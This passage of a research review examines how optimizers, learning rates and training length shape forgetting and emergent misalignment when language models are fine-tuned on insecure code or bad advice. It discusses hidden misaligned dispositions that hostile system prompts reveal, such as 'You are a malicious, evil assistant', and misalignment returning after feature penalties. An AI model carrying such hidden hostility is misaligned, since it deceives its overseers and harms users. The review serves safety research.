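Much of the evidence on optimizers in fine-tuning concerns forgetting, where a model loses what it learned in pretraining. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained a GPT-2 model of about 123 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon. They then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instruction following and code, trying four or five learning rates for each optimizer. They measured learning by the loss on new task examples and forgetting by the loss on held-out web text.

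A higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, so comparing a single pair of runs would be misleading. Liu, Wang and Zhang therefore collected checkpoints from all the runs and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each optimizer reached. In all six combinations of model and task, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the best trade-off. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same gain. The result also held for Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW, as AdamW gave a better trade-off than Muon or LoRA after one epoch of fine-tuning on mathematics.

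Their explanation starts from an approximation. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the damage to old abilities is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the input that the layer receives when the model reads pretraining text. A large update does little harm if it barely acts on those inputs. In the AdamW-pretrained model the inputs were sparser, with more of their size in a few entries, than in the Muon-pretrained one. Under several simplifying assumptions, Liu, Wang and Zhang prove that an optimizer from the same family as the pretraining optimizer comes close to the least possible forgetting for a given gain.

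A much larger study, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), only partly confirms this. It included about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. AdamW was consistently better for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models, but neither optimizer was consistently better on Muon-pretrained models. It is therefore safer to conclude that Muon is a poor match for AdamW-pretrained models than that using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning always helps.

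The paper's main result is that Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW had the better trade-off after fine-tuning. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW became the better choice at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. So a model's pretraining loss doesn't determine how much damage fine-tuning will do.

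### Muon on Adam-pretrained models

Qu and colleagues studied why fine-tuning works less well with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text over a range of learning rates. When the optimizers didn't match, the best learning rate was lower and the best result was worse. They take this as a sign that stronger updates disrupt more of the pretrained knowledge when the optimizers differ.

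LoRA limits how much an update can change, so it should reduce the problem, and it did. The gap in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between matched and mismatched optimizers shrank by 78% on the Adam-pretrained model and 39% on the Muon-pretrained one. Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics and then tested its commonsense reasoning, which the training data didn't cover:

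| Training | Mathematics | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 56.9% |

With full fine-tuning, the model trained with Muon learned less mathematics and forgot more than the model trained with the other optimizer. The two optimizers seem to have reached different solutions, because if they had moved the model along the same path at different speeds, the run that forgot more should also have learned more. However, learning was measured by accuracy on new problems, not by training loss, so the Muon model may have fitted the training answers more closely and still solved fewer new problems.

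LoRA cut the difference in forgetting between the two optimizers from 1.4 points to 0.8 and removed the difference in mathematics. Beyond a rank of about 64, forgetting was rapid with both optimizers and faster with Muon. Many emergent misalignment experiments on open models use LoRA, often at rank 32, so a comparison of optimizers in that setup might show little difference even if they differ a lot in full fine-tuning.

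Liu, Wang and Zhang found that full fine-tuning with the right optimizer beats LoRA on both learning and forgetting. The table seems to contradict this because Qu and colleagues chose learning rates for task performance. Liu, Wang and Zhang also counted runs at lower rates, where full fine-tuning, like LoRA, would learn a little less and forget less.

### Paths between AdamW and Muon solutions

Two trained networks can have very different weights but about the same loss. They are mode-connected if a continuous path through weight space joins them and the loss stays low all along it. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such paths between small GPT-2 models (about 30 and 50 million parameters) that they had trained from scratch.

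Directly averaging the weights of two models usually fails, partly because the same network can store its neurons in different orders. The researchers first aligned the two models, then searched for a third set of weights to link them by two straight segments. Between models trained with the same optimizer, a single straight path raised the loss by 0.18 to 0.45 above the level expected from the endpoints, while the path through the third set of weights raised it by only 0.01 to 0.06.

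A bent path also connected models trained with AdamW to models trained with Muon. In one example, the loss started at 3.51, never rose above 3.55 and ended at 3.48. Along the same path, the stable rank of a weight matrix, which measures how evenly its strength is spread over directions, rose from 61 to 140. The models along the path had a structure that neither optimizer normally produces.

Some of these intermediate models also did better on text from other sources. Along a path built on Wikipedia text, for example, the loss on stories fell below the weighted average of the endpoints' losses. A model can beat this average and still be worse than the better endpoint. If the endpoints had losses of 4.0 and 5.0, a midpoint with a loss of 4.4 would beat the average of 4.5 but not the first endpoint.

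A low-loss path between two solutions is not enough to support the threshold reading, because models along the path can have nearly equal loss and still behave differently on other text. In very narrow networks, such a path may not exist. Zhang, Kim and colleagues construct a two-neuron example in which every path from the AdamW solution to the Muon solution crosses a region of high loss.

### Memorizing the examples or finding the pattern

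*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the optimizer changes how broadly a model generalizes. In one experiment, a small linear network learned to turn each number from 1 to 4 into a fixed pattern. It had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers, and seven outputs, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. SGD and a simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also got the unseen pairings right, whereas the Muon network had memorized each trained pairing separately.

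The solution reading requires cases like this one, where the fit is equal but the breadth differs. A similar difference appeared between SGD and the full version of Muon in a two-layer transformer. The model was trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it did poorly on steps of −2.

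Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the order in which each optimizer learns. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest direction first, which favors a simple rule that covers many cases. Muon learns all directions at once, so it is less likely to find the shared rule. This explanation may not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already contains many shared rules.

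Liu, Wang and Zhang found a similar tendency in language models, this time with AdamW in the comparison. They trained on 40 million tokens of web text after shuffling the words in about half of the passages, so that the model could learn those only by rote. Given 128 tokens, it had to supply the next one:

| Optimizer | Correct, normal text | Correct, shuffled text | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
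| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 2.310 |

The optimizers reached very different losses, so this isn't a matched comparison. Still, Muon had both the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy on normal text, which is hard to explain if it only moved faster along the same training path as the other optimizers.

However, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found that models pretrained with Muon handled corrupted text better than those pretrained with Adam and did better after fine-tuning on new tasks. When Dragutinović and colleagues added a misleading pixel to images of handwritten digits, models trained with SGD relied on the pixel less than models trained with Muon when it was faint, but more when it was bright. Which optimizer generalizes as desired seems to depend on which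 feature of the data is stronger.

### From forgetting to misalignment

These studies are good evidence that optimizers differ in more than speed, but they measure forgetting, text loss and toy generalization, not broad misalignment. An optimizer that does worse on these measures could even produce less misalignment. If hostility appears because fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, Muon should make an Adam-pretrained model more hostile than Adam would, because it causes more forgetting. But if the model becomes hostile by learning a general pattern from the bad examples, an optimizer that favors memorization might keep the effect narrower.

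The second possibility seems to me to fit insecure code better, because GPT-4o still refused almost all harmful requests after that training. That possibility is a weak reason to expect training with Muon to stay narrower, and I wouldn't choose an optimizer on that basis.

To carry the result over, a study could repeat the matched-loss comparison of Zhang and colleagues with optimizers in place of schedules. Each optimizer would need its own range of learning rates. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Muon's update as written above moves a typical weight by only 1/64 of the learning rate, whereas AdamW's first step moves it by the full rate. (Many versions of Muon rescale the update for this reason.)

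The study should also use both an Adam-pretrained and a Muon-pretrained model. If fine-tuning with Muon produced more hostility only in the Adam-pretrained model, the likely cause would be the mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers, whereas more hostility in both models would make Muon itself the more likely cause. The study should include full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, because LoRA may hide the difference between optimizers. It should also include controls fine-tuned on secure code, to distinguish hostility from general damage to the model.

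Finally, the difference should persist when the learning rate changes. Pascanu and colleagues found such a difference in a small experiment. They trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits, two classes at a time. The network forgot the earlier classes much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not reduce the forgetting.

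## Why might broad effects grow later than the trained task?

DeepSeek-V3.1 learned 93% of the insecure-code task before any misalignment appeared, whereas reckless medical advice misaligned models within a few steps. Betley and colleagues also found a delay with code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code, with five random seeds, and tested a checkpoint every 10 steps. They sampled answers and also measured how much probability the model gave to misaligned options in multiple-choice questions, which can reveal a shift before the model gives any hostile answers.

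These probabilities changed quickly at first on both datasets. The insecure-code models diverged from the secure-code models only after about 40 steps, and by then the two groups already wrote different code. The threshold researchers chose therefore does not fully explain the delay. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would help, because the models kept improving at the task after step 40.

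Curvature in the fine-tuning loss, overlap between the model's internal features, and grokking might each connect the task to the broad effects. These three mechanisms imply different effects of learning rate, training length and weight decay.

### Curvature can bend training toward harm

Safe behavior seems to depend on a small number of directions in weight space. In a model with a billion weights, a random update would have only about a ten-millionth of its squared length in any given set of 100 directions. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task should therefore rarely affect safe behavior, yet it often makes models less safe. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*.

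They measure the damage $D$ to a skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, by the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to good answers. Close to the original weights $\theta^*$,

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ records how strongly the model's answers change when the weights move in each direction. Their theory has three conditions:

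- Almost all of the sensitivity in $F$ lies in a few directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient at the start of training has almost no component along those directions.
- The gradient turns toward them as the weights change. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling, and write $\gamma$ for its strength.

An example with two weights shows how this causes a delay. Let $u$ have no effect on alignment, let $v$ be a sensitive weight, and let the fine-tuning loss near the start be $L = -u - \kappa uv$. Both weights start at zero. At that point changing $v$ does nothing for the loss, so only $u$ moves. But the larger $u$ becomes, the more the loss falls when $v$ grows too. With $t$ for training time and $h$ for the sensitivity of alignment to $v$, early training gives

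$$u \approx t, \qquad v \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}hv^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}h\kappa^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time doubles the distance $u$ covers but multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power law for the general case. If the gradient already points along the sensitive directions at the start, the damage grows as $t^2$, so doubling the time only quadruples it.

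This could explain why code and medical advice differ. Training on reckless advice might directly weaken the model's concern for people's safety, while training on insecure code might do so only after other weights have changed. Researchers could test this with little compute by comparing the gradients of the two datasets before training starts. Springer and colleagues' experiments include bad medical advice but no insecure code.

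The proof of the law has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage is a term in $t^4$ minus an error that may be as large as a term in $t^3$. At short times the $t^3$ term is larger, so the bound can be negative and therefore uninformative. The two-weight example doesn't have this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic in $v$. The sensitive directions may also rotate during training, in which case the law holds only if the curvature coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

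### The evidence for curvature

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, most of them with 100 examples. A judge model then scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 |
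| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They also calculated how far each model's weights had moved along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was clearly larger for the two bad-advice datasets than for the harmless ones. With LoRA, which most experiments on emergent misalignment use, the overlap was not clearly related to harmfulness. They describe the damage as inevitable under the paper's conditions and report that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA scores in the table did not rise.

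The overlap comes from the finished weights, so it cannot show whether training moved in a harmful direction from the start or turned toward one later. Springer and colleagues did not estimate the curvature coupling, which would take too much computation, or follow the damage over time, so the fourth-power law is untested. Their evidence that sensitivity lies in a few directions is also weaker than it looks, because they estimated $F$ in 4,096 dimensions from 100 safe answers, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

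A more basic problem is that their test measures lost refusals, which training on insecure code hardly causes. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which was not trained as an assistant. When they placed the questions inside a web-programming task, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. If a model without safety training is affected too, the erosion of that training can't be the whole cause, although they warn that insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart in this setting.

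One result favors the erosion explanation. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs, models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after they controlled for model size. But those models also had more alignment to lose, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the pattern may reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

### Learning rate times steps as a clock

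Springer and colleagues' training time is continuous. Gradient descent with small enough steps follows nearly the same path, with

$$t = \sum_k \eta_k$$

which is the steps-times-rate rule that behavior followed in Luo and colleagues' small models. On this clock, doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps would multiply the early damage by 16.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent emergent misalignment by restricting changes to selected internal features, uses two learning-rate schedules with about the same total amount of updating in the first epoch. In the one-epoch experiments, the learning rate starts at $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and falls linearly to zero. Longer runs use a constant $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$, the average of that schedule.

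The effect of weight decay accumulates over training, as the drift does. In a LoRA run where weight decay shrinks the added weights by about 1%, it would reduce the curvature damage by only 1–2%. Preventing the drift would require far stronger weight decay or a far longer run.

The clock lets us check the fourth-power law against published runs. The GPT-4o run at 3% of the default learning rate covered 3% of the default run's clock time. The law predicts that it would show less than a millionth of the default run's misalignment, and the $t^2$ rule predicts about a thousandth. It showed roughly a quarter. The default run had probably gone far beyond the early phase that the theory describes, and misalignment must have grown much more slowly after that phase.

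DeepSeek-V3.1 points the same way. The table shows how large the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models would have been at three points if it had grown at a fixed power of time to its final 3.06 points, with a constant learning rate:

| Growth | Step 8 | Step 12 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to $t$ | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| In proportion to $t^2$ | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
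| In proportion to $t^4$ | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The actual gap was near zero at step 8, which rules out proportional growth fairly well. By step 12 the gap was statistically significant, which a gap of only 0.02 points could not have been. A short phase of steep growth followed by slower growth would fit both observations. This comparison between the theory and the measured gap is loose, because the theory concerns log-probabilities and the gap is a difference in judges' scores.

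The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps becomes an unreliable measure of training progress when the steps overshoot or random drift matters. AdamW also follows a different path from the one in the theory, even if this product still roughly measures progress along it.

A high learning rate may also lead to a different solution. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes image classifiers that learned first from pictures containing a cue to the correct label, then from pictures without it. After fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the models ignored the cue, and the loss rose sharply along the straight line between their old and new weights. This supports the explanation only if the high-rate runs hadn't simply made more progress in training.

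We could learn little about the settings from the absence of such a barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that low-loss straight paths are common between models that share early training. All fine-tuned copies of a model share its pretraining. But a shared start doesn't guarantee such a path. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, some pairs of text classifiers fine-tuned on the same task had high barriers between them.

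### Overlapping features grow together

Language models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. If so, the directions for these concepts can't all be at right angles, so strengthening one concept also strengthens concepts with similar directions.

The size of this side effect follows from the gradient. Consider a layer that turns an input $x$ into an activation $h = Wx$, and let the strength of concept $j$ be $z_j = w_j^\top h$, where $w_j$ is a direction of length one. Suppose the training examples reward concept 1, such as carelessness about the user's safety. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $-r\,w_1x^\top$, where $r$ shrinks as the model fits the examples. A step of gradient descent adds $\eta r\,w_1x^\top$ to $W$. For a different prompt with input $x'$, concept $j$ therefore changes by

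$$\Delta z_j(x') = \eta r\,(w_j^\top w_1)(x^\top x')$$

How much of a boost spreads from the trained concept to a neighboring one depends on how similar the two concepts are and how similar the two prompts are. If the concepts have a similarity of 0.3 and the prompts 0.5, the neighboring concept receives 15% of the boost.

That share is the same at every step and every learning rate. A higher rate or a longer run strengthens both concepts, and weight decay in LoRA weakens both. The broad part therefore grows in proportion to the task from the first update, as in the earlier toy model. Overlap predicts no delay in the growth itself, so it supports the threshold reading.

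Several experiments show that misalignment is stronger on prompts that resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, leaving those instructions out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. The insecure-code models were also more misaligned when asked to answer in a Python template, including some that had seemed unaffected on the ordinary questions. Li and colleagues' finding that misbehavior fades with distance from the training prompts fits the same formula.

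How similarly a model performs a task in different domains may depend on how well it learned the task before fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* tested this with six synthetic tasks across five domains. Fine-tuning on misaligned answers from one domain caused misalignment to spread further to the other domains on tasks that the original model had performed more accurately. The paper suggests that well-learned tasks rely on computations shared across domains. Six tasks are a small sample, and all of these experiments measured the spread only at the end of training, so they can't establish when it occurred.

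Overlap explains the early effect of medical advice well, because reckless advice is close to what the alignment benchmark tests. The later effect of insecure code is harder to explain. The numbers for DeepSeek-V3.1 make it seem unlikely that the broad concept grows from the start but shows in the answers only above a certain strength. Suppose the probability of insecure code is $1/(1+e^{-(z_1-3)})$, which starts at about 5%, and the learning rate is constant. If the model has made 93% of its task progress by step 8, then $z_1$ and every neighboring concept have already reached about three quarters of their values at step 43. Nearly all the hostility would then have to appear during the last quarter of the growth.

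Betley and colleagues' multiple-choice results are also hard to explain if overlap is the main cause. In that case, the probabilities of misaligned options should have begun to separate as soon as the code did. Variation among seeds could still hide a small early difference.

In the same model, the training loss $L$ late in the run is about $e^{-(z_1-3)}$, so $z_1 \approx 3 - \ln L$. The neighboring concepts therefore grow linearly with $-\ln L$, and Zhang and colleagues found a relation of the same form between loss and misalignment. This is some evidence for overlap, although real training loss also includes a contribution from unpredictable wording that training cannot remove.

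### Grokking and its settings

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking, where a model fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right, can happen in ridge regression. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which has the same effect as weight decay.

Their model has more weights ($m$) than training examples ($n$), so the examples determine at most $n$ directions in weight space. Gradient descent soon fits the weights in those directions. In the remaining directions, the weights keep their random starting values, which add error to predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks these values, by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step.

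Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training error is still above a small threshold $\epsilon$, and $t_2$ the first at which the error on new inputs is below it. For normally distributed inputs and $\eta\lambda \leq 0.01$, Xu and colleagues show that, with high probability,

$$t_1 \leq \frac{n\ln(14m\nu^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\,s}, \qquad t_2 \geq \frac{\ln\!\big((m-n)\nu^2/(8m\epsilon)\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}$$

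Here $\nu^2$ is the variance of the starting weights, and $s$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the training inputs. The usual settings in their experiments were $n = 100$, $m = 1{,}000$, $\eta = 1$, $\nu^2 = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. With a standard estimate of 0.47 for $s$, the bounds are approximately:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Training data fitted by step | New inputs still wrong until at least step |
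|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,500 | 1,200 |

Reducing weight decay can make the delay between fitting and generalizing arbitrarily long. With weight decay as high as $10^{-3}$, the formulas no longer guarantee any delay. The learning rate is in the denominator of both formulas, so doubling it halves the time to fit and the time to generalize, leaving their ratio unchanged. Progress again depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, and weight decay determines how much of that product falls between fitting and generalizing. Simulations agreed with the formulas, and small nonlinear networks responded similarly to the settings.

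Grokking can occur without weight decay, as *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports for a two-layer network. The network first fits the training data with the features it already has ("lazy" training) and later learns features that generalize ("rich" training). Making the training less lazy shortened, and eventually eliminated, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

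The data can also prevent grokking. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) argue that delayed generalization arises when the weights that fit the training examples differ from those that fit the validation examples, and that no choice of training settings can produce it once the two sets of weights match well. With one symmetric split of a modular-arithmetic dataset, their network never generalized.

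Betley and colleagues compare the order of events in their code runs to grokking, but the comparison is doubtful for a single epoch of fine-tuning. The model sees each example once, so the loss is always computed on new examples, and there is no long period in which the model fits old examples but fails on new ones. Fine-tuned models write insecure code for unseen requests early in the run. Their answers to questions from other domains change later, and the training loss never measures those answers.

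The ridge-regression mechanism is also too slow. With AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, weight decay shrinks the weights by about 0.04% in 43 steps and would need on the order of 100,000 steps to have a large effect. LoRA's addition to the weights starts at zero, so weight decay has no random starting component to remove. A transition from lazy to rich training remains possible, especially over many epochs on a small dataset. Neither mechanism explains the early effect of training on medical advice.

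A more direct comparison of the mechanisms would use frequent checkpoints and plot the log-odds of misaligned options against the log-odds of insecure code, each measured relative to a model trained on secure code. If overlapping features are the cause, the plot should be roughly a straight line. If curvature is the cause, it should start flat and bend upward, since $v$ grows with the square of $u$ in the two-weight example. If grokking is the cause, it should stay flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply. Repeating the plot at several learning rates would show whether changing the learning rate moves a model along the same curve or puts it on a different one.

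## Does a model that has stayed narrow remain narrow?

Schreiber and Goldstein counted an early-stopped model as narrow if it showed no significant alignment gap on ordinary prompts. A hostile prompt or further training might still bring out misalignment that the ordinary prompts did not.

### Early-stopped models under hostile prompts

Schreiber and Goldstein checked the first possibility with system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They used six conditions: no system prompt, a request to be helpful, honest and harmless, two hostile prompts ("malicious" and "evil"), and two prompts about insecure or secure code. They tested four versions each of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, collecting 240 completions per version in each condition, or 11,520 in total. They counted a completion as misaligned if it scored 3 or less out of 10 for alignment.

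| Model and prompt | Secure-code control | Early-stopped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompts about code | 60–64% | 36–45% | – |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The control was not trained on insecure code, so its misaligned answers can't come from a disposition learned from that code. Under the "evil" prompt, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was only 9 points worse than the control, about twice the standard error. Most of its misaligned answers therefore seem to reflect how easily a hostile prompt elicits such answers from any fine-tuned copy of this model. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping prevented the misaligned disposition from forming in this model.

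In Qwen3-235B, the control mostly resisted the same prompts, but the early-stopped model did not. The early-stopped model must have learned a disposition from the insecure code that ordinary prompts did not reveal, so early stopping had only hidden it. The model was 62% to 87% of the way from the control to the fully trained model, compared with 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The DeepSeek-V3.1 result is less certain. Even without a hostile prompt, 22% of its control's answers counted as misaligned, so the control is a poor baseline. If the control trained for all 43 steps, it also had about five times as many updates as a model stopped at step 8, which may have done it more general damage. A secure-code control stopped at the same step would be a fairer comparison and might make early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 look worse. Any extra training makes the Qwen3-235B result stronger, because that control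 still did better than the early-stopped model.

A hostile prompt in effect lowers the threshold at which misalignment shows. Qwen3-235B then resembles the unfinished gradient-descent run in the toy example, which already had much of the broad behavior while it still looked narrow. Qwen3-235B may differ from DeepSeek-V3.1 partly because it was trained for more steps, as its last safe checkpoint was step 12 or 24 and DeepSeek-V3.1's was step 8. Running the hostile prompts on several earlier checkpoints would show whether Qwen3-235B also had a stage at which it had learned the task but had no hidden disposition toward misalignment.

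The test follows a protocol from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removed it afterward. The models still learned the narrow behavior but were much less misaligned on other questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. But some system prompts brought broad misalignment back, including "You write insecure code", which never appeared in training and contains no instruction to be hostile.

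### Blocking the features behind misalignment

Early stopping and low learning rates limit how much a model changes overall. *BLOCK-EM*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, instead restricts a few specific changes and lets the rest of training proceed. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on bad financial advice and looked for features whose strength had changed. They kept a feature if steering it one way made the original model misaligned and steering it the other way repaired the misaligned model. Their main experiments use 20 such features at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. During a new fine-tuning run, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

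$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\left[\sum_{j\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_j-z_j^0)^2+\sum_{j\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_j^0-z_j)^2\right]$$

$z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the model under training, and $z_j^0$ is its strength in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that grow as a model becomes misaligned, and $K^-$ contains those that shrink. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction. It is averaged over the answer tokens, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

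After one epoch with $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the penalty had reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six training domains. The penalized features came from the financial model alone, so the domains seem to share much of the mechanism. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the rate at which the models gave the bad advice they had been trained on fell by a relative 4.1%. A penalty on 20 random features did not reduce misalignment.

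Stronger penalties can make more answers incoherent. With financial advice, $\lambda = 100{,}000$ cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and kept incoherence near its usual level.

These results show that a model can learn to give bad advice in one domain without becoming broadly misaligned. The penalty raised the training loss only modestly, so the narrow models fitted the data nearly as well as the broad ones. This supports one part of the solution reading, that narrow and broad solutions can fit the data about equally well. But the penalty made these models narrow, so the results don't show that a different learning rate or optimizer would also produce narrow models.

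### Misalignment returns with more epochs

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment came back even with strong penalties. After two epochs at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned, compared with 40% after one epoch with no penalty.

The longer runs used a constant learning rate of $3.75\times10^{-5}$. This is the average rate of the one-epoch schedule, which falls linearly from $7.5\times10^{-5}$ to zero, so both schedules should move a model about the same distance by the end of the first epoch. The match is rough because the falling schedule does three quarters of its total updating in the first half of the epoch, and the sum of its squared rates, which matters for random drift, is a third larger than the constant schedule's.

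In the second epoch, the constant rate adds the same total again, whereas the falling schedule would already have reached zero. The second epoch also repeats every example, so either the extra updating or the repetition could have caused the return. One epoch at a constant $7.5\times10^{-5}$ would give the same total without repetition and could help separate the two explanations.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three ways in which the model might get around the penalty. The features could have changed their meaning, later layers could have recreated the misalignment, or the model could have switched to other features at layer 20 or before it. Several results favor the last explanation:

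- The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not simply become active again.
- The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well. This makes a change in the features' meaning less likely, although good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature still means the same thing.
- Misalignment returned even when the layers after layer 20 were frozen.
- Replacing the layer-20 activation of each generated token with the original model's eliminated misalignment, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers kept their new weights, so those weights alone were not enough to cause it.

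A new search also found other features at layer 20 that could steer the misaligned model, though less strongly than the first set (an average score of 14% against 24%). Blocking both sets together kept misalignment lower in every epoch. The combined set's size may help explain this result, since it had 100 features instead of 20 and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found elsewhere that larger sets generally suppress more misalignment. A set of 100 features chosen without the second search would have been a better control.

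The return of broad misalignment suggests that ordinary training keeps pushing a model toward it even after one way of reaching it is blocked. A model that is still narrow after one epoch may therefore be on its way to becoming broadly misaligned, as early-stopped Qwen3-235B seems to have been.

### Alternating risky and sound advice

Further training can also use different data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases. The advice was risky, then sound, then risky again in some runs, and sound, then risky, then sound again in others. They used two LoRA setups, one with a single rank-1 adapter and the other with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions at regular checkpoints.

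When the answers had similar lengths, a recovered model became misaligned again in the second risky phase. In the runs that began with sound advice, misalignment fluctuated more during the risky phase but still reached relatively high rates. A period of good behavior therefore gave no lasting protection, whether it came before or after the bad data. The result is less informative about narrowness itself, because the sound advice also teaches the model to stop giving the risky advice.

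Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign during training that misalignment was beginning. Earlier work had reported a clear spike in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, together with a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. In the replication, the only clear spike in the gradient norm within a phase came near step 200, and Rao and colleagues regard it as spurious. The norm also jumped near steps 700 and 1,400, where the data changed.

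To detect turns, they compared the weights at each checkpoint with those five steps earlier and five steps later. With $v_t$ for the weights at step $t$, the measure is

$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t+5}-v_t,\; v_{t-5}-v_t\right)$$

$c_t$ is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn back completely. In the rank-1 setup, $c_t$ rose sharply near step 200 of the first risky phase but not in the later phases, where it went up and down repeatedly. The peaks did not match the changes in behavior. However, the misalignment curve that Rao and colleagues cite for this comparison comes from the rank-32 setup, so the mismatch is weak evidence against a link within the rank-1 runs.

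Gradients were smaller on sound advice than on risky advice. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that the model resists misalignment. Answer length could also explain the difference. The loss is an average over tokens, and averaging over a longer answer cancels more of the noise in the gradient. If the gradient curves come from the runs with the longer sound answers, the gradients on sound advice should be smaller even if the model doesn't resist misalignment.

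### Penalizing drift or mixing in general data

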